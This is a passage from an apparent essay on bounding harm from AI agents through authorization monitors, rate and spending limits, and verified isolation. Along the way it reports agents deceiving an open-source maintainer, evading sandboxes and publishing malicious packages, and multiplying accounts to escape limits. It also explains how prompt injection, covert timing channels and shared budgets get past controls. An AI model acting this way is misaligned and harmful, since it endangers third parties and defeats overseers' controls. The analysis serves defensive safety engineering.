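The zero for GPT-5.4 does not show that the monitor stops every attack. The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o exploited gaps in what the monitor covers. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which never reaches the monitor. Others worked because the policy did not protect the argument the attacker had chosen, or because nobody had marked the source of a value as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao finalized the policies before the runs, so the same gaps were there for GPT-5.4, but its actions happened not to expose them.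 A more capable model trying to do harm could look for them.

Uchibeke reports a public contest with a similar limitation, in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But Uchibeke, who founded the company that runs the contest, describes the strictest policy as one that grants no rights and has a $0 limit. The result therefore shows that the monitor kept refusing when people had persuaded the model, but not that it can tell a good payment from a bad one.

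A better experiment would leave out the persuasion and send the attacker's request straight to the monitor. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this with 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, and assumes that the model is already compromised. To justify that assumption, it cites a contest in which some of 272,000 attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. This comes closer to a capability-independent claim, although 609 attacks are only a sample of the possible output sequences.

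Authorization checks add little delay. Each of AGENTCAP's checks takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. The Open Agent Passport takes a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time, while most tool calls take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds. The main drawbacks are unfinished tasks and the work of writing a good policy.

### Permitted actions that are broader than they look

A monitor can work perfectly and still allow serious harm, because an entry in the policy may cover more than its author realised. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent ran in a virtual machine that could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. That address also accepts file uploads to any customer's account, so a user's files could end up in an attacker's account even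 though the sandbox worked as designed.

Anthropic concluded that each entry on the list grants every function that anyone can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a set of places the agent could talk to. It now allows requests to its own address only if they carry that session's token. In a safety case, P therefore has to list functions and arguments. "May connect to the bank's website" could include opening a new line of credit, whereas "may pay a supplier on this list up to $500" does not.

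The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

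No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this a failure of authority, as opposed to a failure of containment like the one at OpenAI, where agents defeated the isolation. AISI could have defended the claim that its own internal systems were safe from the agents, but not the same claim about everyone else on the internet, because the permitted set included almost anything an agent could do there.

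AISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, so 10 in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave. But a capability-independent claim doesn't need a rate. The opponent in the replacement test could have used open internet access to do far worse than these agents did. AISI notes that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented a worse outcome. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing has resumed with tighter limits on internet access. AISI (2026) has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

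### The confused deputy

Sometimes an agent's permissions are narrow enough, but it uses them for the wrong person. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler had the right to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own rights on behalf of someone who lacked them.

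An AI agent is always in this position, since it holds its owner's rights and reads text from strangers. A monitor that checks only whether the agent may send money will approve a payment that a stranger asked for. AGENTCAP therefore checks where the recipient's name came from. If the user's task and the supplier list are the only trusted sources, even the opponent can pay only recipients who appear in one of them. This limit holds for every model, as long as the monitor tracks sources correctly and the opponent cannot add names to the supplier list.

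Such a check can't help when the user has effectively let someone else make the decision. *The LLMbda Calculus* discusses an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document. If an attacker wrote the document, the agent pays the attacker by doing what the user asked. The monitor could also require the recipient to be on the supplier list, but it would then block payments to any new supplier.

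### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

Two actions that are harmless separately can do damage together, as when an agent reads the payroll and then sends an email. AGENTCAP lets the policy's author forbid such pairs, and an analyzer program looks for dangerous ones before the agent runs. In a banking policy with 11 permissions, the analyzer checked all 55 pairs, confirmed that nine were forbidden, and found no remaining pair that would let sensitive data out. In a customer-service policy, it found two rules that together mistakenly made it impossible to delete a customer.

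Checking pairs is easy because n permissions form only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. But some harms need three steps, and 11 permissions can form 2,048 sets, without counting the order of the steps or how often the agent repeats them. Repeated payments still need the cap on the total.

The monitor has to track past reads, as in Schneider's example, as well as current tokens, because an agent that has read the payroll still has the salaries in its context after the token that allowed the read has expired. If the agent can keep notes between sessions, the monitor has to keep its record of reads across sessions too, a problem that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave to future work. A developer who can't track all this could split the work between two agents that share no files or messages, one with access to the payroll and the other with access to email.

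### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

One objection to default-deny authorization is that people want agents for open-ended work. Someone who asks an assistant to organise a move to another country can't say beforehand which websites, forms and payments the move will involve. A short list of permissions will block the job, but a list long enough to allow it may permit almost anything.

Many business tasks are less open-ended than this. A company knows what its payments agent is for and can write a policy for that one job. AGENTCAP's results suggest that such a policy need not interfere much with the agent's work. But the people who wrote its policies had read descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, so they knew what kind of work to allow for. A company with a stable routine also knows this in advance, but a seller of a general-purpose assistant doesn't.

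Another option is to have a model write a policy for each new task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their monitor, AGENTCAP, with Progent, which does this. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of ordinary tasks, against 78% for AGENTCAP, and stopped about as many attacks. Progent's policies often permitted only the values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate requests. Uchibeke cites a web-browsing system in which models did better, predicting the right policy more than 94% of the time.

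Even a 100% result in a trial would not satisfy the replacement test. If a model writes the policy, the test puts an opponent in its place, and the opponent will permit whatever it intends to do. The developer can add a fixed outer policy, written by people, that no generated policy can widen. Suppose the outer policy allows payments of up to $500 to listed suppliers, and for today's task a model narrows this to one payment of $310 to Norton Paper. If the model gets it wrong, the agent might fail at its task or pay the wrong supplier, but it still can't exceed the outer policy. The capability-independent claim then depends only on the outer policy. The generated policy may make harm less likely in practice, but it doesn't lower H.

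A developer can also verify a plan before it runs, which suits CaMeL because its planner writes the whole program first. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "no email after the agent has read the payroll". A checker can then test a plan against the rule, so the developer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the plan. People still have to write the rule, but one rule may cover thousands of tasks without anyone having to list them.

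For the rest, the developer has to accept an agent that does less, or ask a person to approve the exceptions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) argues for accepting less. It proposes constraints on agents that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", and presents this as a good trade-off between usefulness and security. An assistant for a move abroad could compare removal firms and fill in forms, but have no way to submit a form or pay a deposit. Its owner would have to submit the forms and pay the deposit, which would make the assistant less convenient.

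## Rate limits and spending limits

The payments agent needs both a list of permitted actions and a cap on the total it can pay. A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time, counted in units such as payments, emails or bytes. A spending limit is a rate limit counted in money. A limiter only counts, so an engineer can calculate the most it will let through without knowing anything about the model.

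### The token bucket

Network engineers often limit traffic with a token bucket, a counter that gains credits at a steady refill rate r up to a maximum b, the burst allowance. Each unit of traffic uses one credit, and when the credits run out, further requests wait or fail. (Engineers call the credits "tokens", but they are unrelated to permission tokens.) Arch Linux's *TC(8)*, a manual page for Linux traffic controls, describes a bucket that starts full, so a sender can use the whole burst allowance at once and then has to keep to the refill rate.

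To find the most that can pass in a period of length T, count the credits. The counter holds at most b at the start and gains at most rT along the way. Each unit costs one credit and the counter can't go below zero, so the number of units N that pass satisfies

N ≤ b + rT.

The bound holds for every sequence of outputs. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, plots it as a straight line with slope r, shifted up by the size of the bucket. A compliant sender's running total cannot rise above this line.

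As with any other monitor, the argument assumes that nothing bypasses the limiter and that the agent can't change it. The agent must also be unable to change the limiter's clock, because otherwise it could fill the bucket at any time by setting the clock forward.

The limiter also belongs at the last step before the harm. Traffic can be within a limit at one router and exceed it at a later one if packets pile up in between. Similarly, if the company limits the rate of the agent's requests but the bank releases approved payments only on Fridays, a week's money leaves at once. It is also safer for a payment limiter to refuse excess requests than to queue them the way Linux queues network traffic, because queued payments might keep draining the account after somebody had switched off the agent.

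Many limits count spending by calendar day instead, which lets an agent spend twice the limit around the reset. If the bank's $5,000 daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can pay out $5,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $5,000 at 12:01 a.m. A token bucket with b = $5,000 and r = $5,000 a day would allow only about $5,007 in those two minutes. But it would also allow $10,000 over 24 hours, because the agent can spend the burst allowance and then each credit as it arrives. To lose no more than $5,000 in any 24 hours, the company has to keep the burst allowance plus one day's refill to $5,000, for example $1,000 and $4,000.

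### From a count to a harm

To turn the count into a limit on harm, multiply it by the worst that one unit can do:

H = h(b + rT).

Here h is the largest harm that one more unit can add, and T is the time from the first harmful action until someone notices and stops the system. Take a payments agent with a burst allowance of $2,000 and a refill rate of $2,000 a day, at a company whose accountant would catch a fraud within three days. If a stolen dollar costs the company a dollar, then

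H = $2,000 + 3 × $2,000 = $8,000.

The premises about h and T need different evidence. The value of h depends on what a permitted payment can do. If the agent could pay an organisation under sanctions, one dollar might bring a fine of thousands, and $8,000 would be far too low a value for H. A lawyer can look into that without knowing how quickly the accountant works. A nightly review would cut T to one day and H to $4,000 without changing h.

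Some harms don't grow in proportion to the amount taken. A stolen file, for example, may be useless until the thief has nearly all of it. The formula is then a poor guide, because the last few units cause most of the harm. It makes more sense to check whether b + rT can reach the size of the file.

### How long until someone notices?

T is usually the weaker premise. The opponent in the replacement test knows how the accountant works and would choose payments that look normal. The claim that the accountant will notice within three days is therefore partly an estimate of how well the model can hide a fraud, and H has no limit unless something else limits T.

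Detection can take months. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet and did not find an incident from January until August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If T is seven months, the payments agent could cost the company more than $420,000.

Stopping harm can be quicker than detecting it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, describes how contractors obtained a key to some of Anthropic's models that spring. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but Mythos Preview had been accessible for roughly two weeks.

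Automatic monitoring helps, but it doesn't make T a fixed number. Anthropic's monitor sampled only 0.2% of the traffic that included AISI's cyber incidents, or one request in 500, according to ai.rud.is. When a harmful request is sampled, the monitor, which is itself a model, still has to recognise it, and the alert has to reach a person. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two occasions when the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged the deletions, but a later filtering stage did not pass them on to the staff who review such cases.

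### Limits that expire

A company can cap T by making the limit expire unless a person renews it. Suppose the agent's budget lasts three days, after which the limiter refuses every payment until the accountant renews the budget. The payments stop on the third day, however well the agent hides a fraud. The $8,000 figure then depends on a clock instead of the accountant's skill at spotting fraud. A prepaid card is simpler because it has no refill, so r = 0 and the agent can spend at most b, for any T.

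Anthropic applies the same idea to its own staff. According to its May 2025 report on security measures, employees who need access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, get only temporary permission, which expires automatically.

Renewal protects the company only if the accountant checks records the agent can't fake, for example by comparing the bank's own statement with invoices that the suppliers have confirmed by phone. Each time the accountant renews without looking, the possible loss grows by three days' refill, or $6,000. The loss grows by $8,000 if renewal also fills the bucket back up, so the counter should carry over from one period to the next. Whatever model it runs on, the agent can spend at most $8,000 between one renewal and the next, but whether the fraud is found at renewal depends on the accountant.

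### One agent or two hundred

If the company runs 200 payments agents, each with its own limit, the possible loss is 200 × $8,000, or $1.6 million. One limit shared by all the agents, with the original settings, would keep the possible loss at $8,000.

The agents would then have $2,000 a day between them, or $10 each, and one faulty agent could use it all before the others had paid anybody. A shared limit is more practical when the agents rarely all need money on the same day. If together they never pay out more than $30,000 a day, the company can set both the burst allowance and the daily refill to $30,000. H is then $120,000, less than a tenth of $1.6 million. The company can also keep the individual limits so that no single agent uses up the shared limit. The agents have to share one counter, because ten servers that each keep their own count will allow ten times as much spending.

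If an agent can create identities at will, separate limits for each identity don't bound its total, because the bound for n identities is n(b + rT) and n has no maximum. One of the agents in AISI's July tests registered more than one account on a public service. An agent that can start sub-agents, each with a fresh budget, can get around the limit in the same way. The company should therefore attach the limit to something the agent can't multiply, such as the bank account.

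### Harms that fit in one unit

A limiter can count bytes leaving a network just as it counts dollars. If a network lets out 10 gigabytes (GB) a day, copying a one-terabyte file of model weights out of it takes 100 days. If the burst allowance is also 10 GB and a person has to renew the limit every three days, at most 40 GB, or 4% of the file, can leave between renewals. A thief who accepts a less accurate copy could shrink the file first, so the developer should do this calculation for the smallest version worth stealing. A version a quarter of the size would take 25 days to copy out.

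The same network might hold a 256-bit encryption key, which is 32 bytes. A daily allowance of 10 GB has room for more than 300 million such keys, and any cap low enough to stop one key from leaving would also stop every email.

An agent must be able to send at least one unit to do anything, so H can't be lower than h. Rate limits therefore bound harms that grow with the number of units sent, but they don't prevent harms that a single unit can cause.

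The harm from spam, cloud computing bills and mass deletions grows with quantity. A cap of 20 deleted jobs an hour would have limited the damage in both of the Mythos Preview accidents. Distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers, also requires many transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack includes a volume of roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. A cap on transcripts per customer helps against this as long as customers can't easily open new accounts. The 10 GB cap on outgoing data is too high to help, because 10,000 transcripts of 100 kilobytes each total only 1 GB.

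A rate limit does not prevent harms that take only one permitted action. An agent can reveal an informant's name in one message, erase the only backup with one command, or open the wrong valve in a chemical plant. The same permission can allow both these harms and harms that take many actions. A hospital that lets an agent open 50 patient records a day limits bulk theft of records, but a stalker looking for one patient's address needs only one record.

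Counting a smaller unit sometimes helps. One command can delete a whole folder, so a limit of 20 delete commands an hour prevents very little, and a limit of 20 deleted files is much stricter. For passwords and keys, keeping them away from the agent is better than limiting their use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends that the programs behind an agent's tools hold the passwords and never return them in their output.

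### Egress bandwidth controls

Since May 2025, Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights, to limit how fast anyone could steal them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced that Claude Opus 4 would run under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards with more than 100 security controls, including these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". A list of planned security measures that Anthropic published in October 2024 did not include them, and the full report of May 2025 calls them experimental.

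The controls take advantage of the large size of the weights. Anthropic wanted to make transfer rates so low that thieves would have great difficulty copying the weights out before someone detected the theft, even if the thieves had already compromised much of the company's other security. Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

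Later documents add little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the limits make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, and that employees watch for jobs using unusual amounts of outgoing bandwidth. The report on Mythos Preview repeats this description. The August 2026 report again lists the limits among ten notable controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, and ai.rud.is points out that readers can't tell which six.

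The descriptions from May 2025 and February 2026 give no rate, so an outsider can't calculate how much could leave in a given time. The controls they describe also rely on detection, so T depends on how well the thief hides. The limiter also has to keep working during the attack. Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 security would stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with newly discovered exploits, so a claim about any attacker would need a limiter that is harder to defeat. This could be a slow physical link. An allowance of 10 GB a day is about 0.93 megabits per second, and a link that can't go any faster can't exceed the allowance, whatever the software requests.

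A popular AI service sends out too much data to run under such a limit. If ten million customers each receive 100 kilobytes of text a day, a terabyte leaves the network daily, which is the size of the weight file in the example. The developer would have to send text to customers by a separate route and show that nobody can smuggle the weights out inside it, which is a covert-channel problem.

Anthropic presented the limits in 2025 as a step towards networks with no outside connection. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that such networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had tested a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

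### Pressure to raise the limit

Any limit that blocks useful work will lead people to request exceptions. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work it still had to do. It has also stopped defining its safety levels by specific lists of required controls, which it found "overly rigid". A company has good reasons to want that flexibility, but a safety case that uses b + rT needs b and r to stay fixed.

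Suppose invoices pile up in December, and a manager raises the payments agent's burst allowance and daily refill from $2,000 to $10,000 to clear them. If nobody lowers them afterward, H stays at $40,000, while the safety case still gives $8,000. The opponent in the replacement test could cause the backlog by paying slowly, then ask for a higher limit. The company can make every increase expire after a day and ask the bank to refuse any increase above a fixed ceiling. The company then has to calculate H from that ceiling.

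### Budgets and circuit breakers

Platforms for AI agents are starting to combine several such limits. Podala Narasimha's framework, published in October 2026, is for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. It limits how many tool calls each agent and each session can make, how many changes they can make in a given period, how much text the model can process, and how much money they can spend.

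The framework also has circuit breakers, which stop an agent after a warning sign and hand the problem to a person. A breaker trips when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, when the policy repeatedly blocks its requests, or when a change doesn't improve whatever set off the alert. In one example, an agent keeps restarting a program that is failing because of a database fault, and each restart makes the outage worse. The budget and the breaker end the loop after a limited number of attempts. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker. That seems plausible, although the paper includes no measurements of how well the framework works.

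A budget of ten restarts a day holds for any agent. A breaker that trips on failed repairs will stop a confused agent, but an adversarial agent could do harm with changes that succeed, or make the measurements look better. The developer should therefore calculate H from the budgets alone and treat the breaker only as a way to reduce expected harm. Per-program budgets are also weak if the agent can create new programs, because each one gets its own budget.

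### Improper use within the limit

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that a rate limit cannot distinguish a legitimate call from one directed by an attacker. If the company's real invoices come to $2,000 a day, a limit high enough to pay them also allows $2,000 a day of theft. The attacker could also stay within the limit but spend the whole allowance on duplicate payments to one supplier, leaving the others unpaid.

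The company therefore has to keep b + rT high enough to allow its legitimate work, but it can still lower h by restricting what each payment can do. For example, if the supplier list includes only firms that have agreed in writing to refund mistaken payments, the company may get most of the $8,000 back.

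## Verified isolation

A rate limit applies only to traffic that passes through the limiter, and a list of permitted actions applies only to requests that reach the monitor. Safety arguments based on either one therefore assume that the agent has no other way out. Engineers try to make this true by isolating the agent, which means running it in an environment with only the connections they have chosen. It is hard to show that no others exist, partly because two programs can communicate through things that engineers wouldn't normally think of as connections.

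### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. Suppose a firm runs a supplier's tax program on its payroll. The firm can stop the program from opening other files, but the program has to read the payroll to calculate the tax. Wrong tax figures would be evidence of an error, but the firm will usually never find out if the program leaks the salaries. Lampson wanted a method that would prevent "an arbitrary program" from leaking data, even if that stopped the program from working, so his standard, like the replacement test, covers the worst program anyone could write.

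Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and its owner can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the supplier's bill, whose last few digits could encode part of a salary. Covert channels carry information even though they weren't meant for communication. For example, the program could alternate between heavy and light processor use, and another program on the same computer could read the pattern from changes in its own speed.

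Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He thought this was sufficient but "quite impractical", since even harmless programs need the operating system to read files and manage memory. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

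### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a definition in 1982 that doesn't require a list of channels. A system satisfies noninterference if what an outside observer sees does not vary with what happens inside. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes it as a relation between two parts of a system, in which nothing one part does can influence what the other part later sees. For an isolated agent, write view(σ) for everything observable outside when the model sends the outputs σ. The condition is:

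view(σ) = view(σ′) for every σ and σ′.

If noninterference holds, and view(σ) includes everything on the outside that could be harmed, then harm(σ) is the same for every σ, including when the model sends nothing. Noninterference is therefore the strongest kind of capability-independent claim. A reference monitor can't enforce it, because the property is defined by comparing different runs, so engineers have to design the whole system to satisfy it and then prove that it does.

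Suppose a computer runs an agent and also offers a public calculator. The calculator has its own processor and memory, and it releases every answer exactly one second after the question. A user who asks for the square of 7 gets 49 one second later whatever the agent does, so the system satisfies noninterference.

Now suppose that the agent and the calculator share a processor, and the calculator answers as soon as it can. The answer takes 0.1 seconds when the agent is idle and 0.3 seconds when the agent is busy. The user still gets 49 every time, but the agent can send a 1 by staying busy and a 0 by staying idle, so isolation fails through timing alone.

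At one question per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes. In practice, other programs also slow the calculator down, so the observer would misread some of the bits. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero. If the observer misreads each bit with probability p, information theory gives the best possible rate, in bits per question:

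C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With p = 0.4, which is only a little better than guessing, C is about 0.03, and the key takes about two and a half hours.

Closing a timing channel hurts performance. In the example, every user has to wait a full second for an answer that was ready in a tenth of a second. Lipner warned of "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" in a 1975 reply to Lampson, quoted in lecture notes from Portland State University (2007). The notes trace the problem to shared resources, because the more efficiently programs share a machine, the more each one affects the others.

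For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the easier alternative of limiting how much a covert channel can carry. Like a cap on outgoing data, this can protect large files but not keys. At one bit per second, a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 250,000 years to leak.

### Grades of isolation

People use the word "isolated" for very different arrangements. The table grades five of them by what somebody has verified.

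| Arrangement | What somebody has verified | What could still make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration nobody checked | Nothing | A wrong setting that has been there from the start |
| A tested container | The connections that testers tried from inside all failed | A path they did not try, or a flaw in the kernel |
| A virtual machine | Similar tests, with a separate kernel for the agent | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |
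| A formally verified kernel | A proof about the kernel's code | A false premise about the hardware or the set-up |
| Physical separation with a one-way link | The wiring, and the direction in which the link can carry data | An overlooked physical channel, or a person who carries data across |

A container is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. All containers on a machine still share one kernel, the core software that controls memory, files and devices. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in the parts that a container can reach may let a program escape.

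A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor allocates the real hardware, so an agent that takes over the kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and notes that two of them would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine. Only those two count in the replacement test. The other four help against ordinary mistakes, but they work only if the model hasn't taken control of the virtual machine.

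Isolation of either kind can also keep secrets away from the agent. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that included a request to send out the colleague's cloud credentials. Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the connection and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, measures that require no assumptions about the model.

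Physical separation removes the shared hardware. A one-way link can then bring data in, for example through an optical cable with a light source on the outside and only a sensor on the inside. No software can make the sensor emit light, so nothing can come back along the cable, whatever model is inside. This depends on the equipment being as described, which an inspector can check by looking at it. The sender never gets confirmation that a message arrived, so it may have to send everything several times. The inspector also has to consider radio signals, shared power supplies and the staff who go in and out.

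### What the seL4 proofs establish

Few organisations can afford separate hardware for every agent. The best-supported alternative is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that other software can't provide). Its developers completed the first machine-checked proof of an operating-system kernel's code on 29 July 2009. The verified code is about 10,000 lines long, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*.

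The central result is functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does exactly what a mathematical specification describes. This rules out whole classes of common programming errors, including the memory errors behind many break-ins. But a kernel that follows a bad specification can still be insecure, so further proofs cover security. Integrity means that a program running on the kernel can't change data without authorisation. Confidentiality, or control of information flow, means that it can't learn anything from another program without authorisation. The proofs also rule out one program interfering with another's access to resources.

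These proofs cover every request a program could make to the kernel, so a more capable program gains nothing by searching for a clever one. Testing can't provide this guarantee, however many attackers take part.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. In 2026, version 17.0.0 fixed more problems in code outside the proofs, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of them. Thorough searches have kept finding flaws in the unverified code. This is good evidence for the proofs, but it also means that anyone who uses seL4 in a safety case has to know exactly which code the proofs cover.

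The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the premises. The main ones are:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Some low-level code is correct without proof. On Arm processors this includes about 340 lines of assembly code, and there are also about 1,200 lines of start-up code that load the kernel and prepare its memory.
- No device overwrites the kernel's memory. Network cards and graphics processors often access memory directly, without going through the main processor, so the software that controls them needs its own verification.
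- For confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could flow. The seL4 Foundation writes of this premise, "We know this not to be the case." The model leaves out timing, so the proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but would not detect the leak in the calculator example.

Whoever sets up the system also has to grant the right permissions. If a developer gives the agent write access to the monitor's memory, seL4 will let the agent use it.

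Later work has relaxed some of the premises. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. On some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

Other gaps remain. Developers have found defects in unverified configurations of the kernel, including the one that uses several processor cores, as almost every modern server does. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, also notes that although the code provably matches the specification, nobody has yet proved that the specification provides everything a developer would expect from reading the manual. A developer who builds a monitor on seL4 may therefore be relying on behavior that the manual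 describes but nobody has proved.

### The processor flaws of 2018

In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that affected almost all x86 processors from the previous two decades. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors. Spectre also affected several models of Arm processor.

Modern processors save time by working ahead. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data that has not yet arrived, the processor predicts the outcome and runs the instructions that would follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. On the flawed processors, however, some side effects remained, such as which data the processor had loaded into its cache, a small, fast memory. A program could make the processor work ahead on data the program was not allowed to read, then infer that data from these side effects.

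Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, disclosed in *Crisis* (2018) that both flaws affected the kernel. The group's answer to whether one program on seL4 could use Spectre to attack another was "an unequivocal yes".

The seL4 confidentiality proof shows that certain leaks cannot happen if the hardware behaves like the proof's model of it. No step in the seL4 proofs was wrong, and the kernel's record of no defects in verified code still stands, because it counts only errors in the code. But some processors did not behave like the model, and anyone who cited the proof as evidence that a system on those processors kept its secrets would have been wrong for as long as the system had run on them.

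A processor is much too complicated for its buyers to check, so they have to assume that it works as described, much as users of a signature scheme rely on cryptographic assumptions. Some processor flaws existed for about twenty years before anyone published them. A more capable searcher might have found them sooner, and may find others today.

One way to reduce this risk is to rely on fewer hardware features. Muen, another small kernel designed to keep programs apart, was not vulnerable to Meltdown. Like seL4, it depended on the processor, but it isolated programs using only the hardware support for virtual machines, and Meltdown broke a different mechanism. Muen's developers credit their decision to use a single isolation mechanism. A simple design does have fewer premises that can fail, but a flaw in the virtual-machine hardware could still have seriously compromised Muen.

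The seL4 researchers have since worked on removing the timing premise. Sison explains their approach, called time protection. Where the hardware allows it, each program gets its own section of the cache. The kernel wipes anything that programs must share before it switches from one to the next. Wiping takes longer if the first program left more behind, which would itself be a signal, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

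Time protection works in experiments to the extent that the processor supports it, but most processors lack at least one feature it needs, such as a way to wipe certain shared parts. An experimental processor from a collaboration with ETH Zürich has all the missing features. The proof that seL4 enforces time protection on suitable hardware was still in progress in July 2026. For now, a developer who needs a guarantee against timing leaks on ordinary servers should not let the agent share a machine with anything outsiders can observe.

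### Environments that were supposed to be offline

The failures that became public in 2026 had much simpler causes than processor design. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected. An outside company, Irregular, had built all four evaluations. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

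Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to be connected to the internet, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

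That result is reassuring, but it depends on the first scan picking out the right transcripts and on a model correctly identifying what they contained. Testing each environment's connection before the evaluation started would have been far easier. The models did not have to get past any barrier to get out, so even an accurate estimate of their capability would not have shown Anthropic that the environments were open.

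Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It found other misconfigurations in its own test environments, which models had used without compromising anything outside. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to allow no outside connection except the one to the service that runs the model. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.

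Checking that an environment has no route to the internet produces evidence about the environment, which applies equally to the next model. Having a model try to escape is also worthwhile, because a successful attempt reveals a flaw that engineers can repair. But a failed attempt is only evidence about that model's ability to find a flaw, so a safety case can't use it to support a claim about every model.

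Configuring controls well does not guarantee isolation if the controls can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in August 2026, reports that models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

In a safety case, "isolated" can describe either what the designers intended or a property that somebody has checked, such as "this machine has no network connection other than the cable to the log server". A statement of intent is not a claim about the system as it exists, so it is not a capability-independent claim. A checked property can be one, but only if its premises hold. Each premise needs the name of the person who last confirmed it and the date they did so, because an environment that passed inspection in March may have a new connection by June.

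Developers of agent software seem better at building isolation than at checking it. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 public agent projects and found that intermediate isolation was common but high-assurance auditing was rare. Some projects gave agents broad power to run commands with minimal controls. Hu also rejects the assumption that more capable systems have more mature controls. The study is based on source code and technical documents, so it shows which protections developers included but not how many would hold.

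### Shared services are part of the boundary

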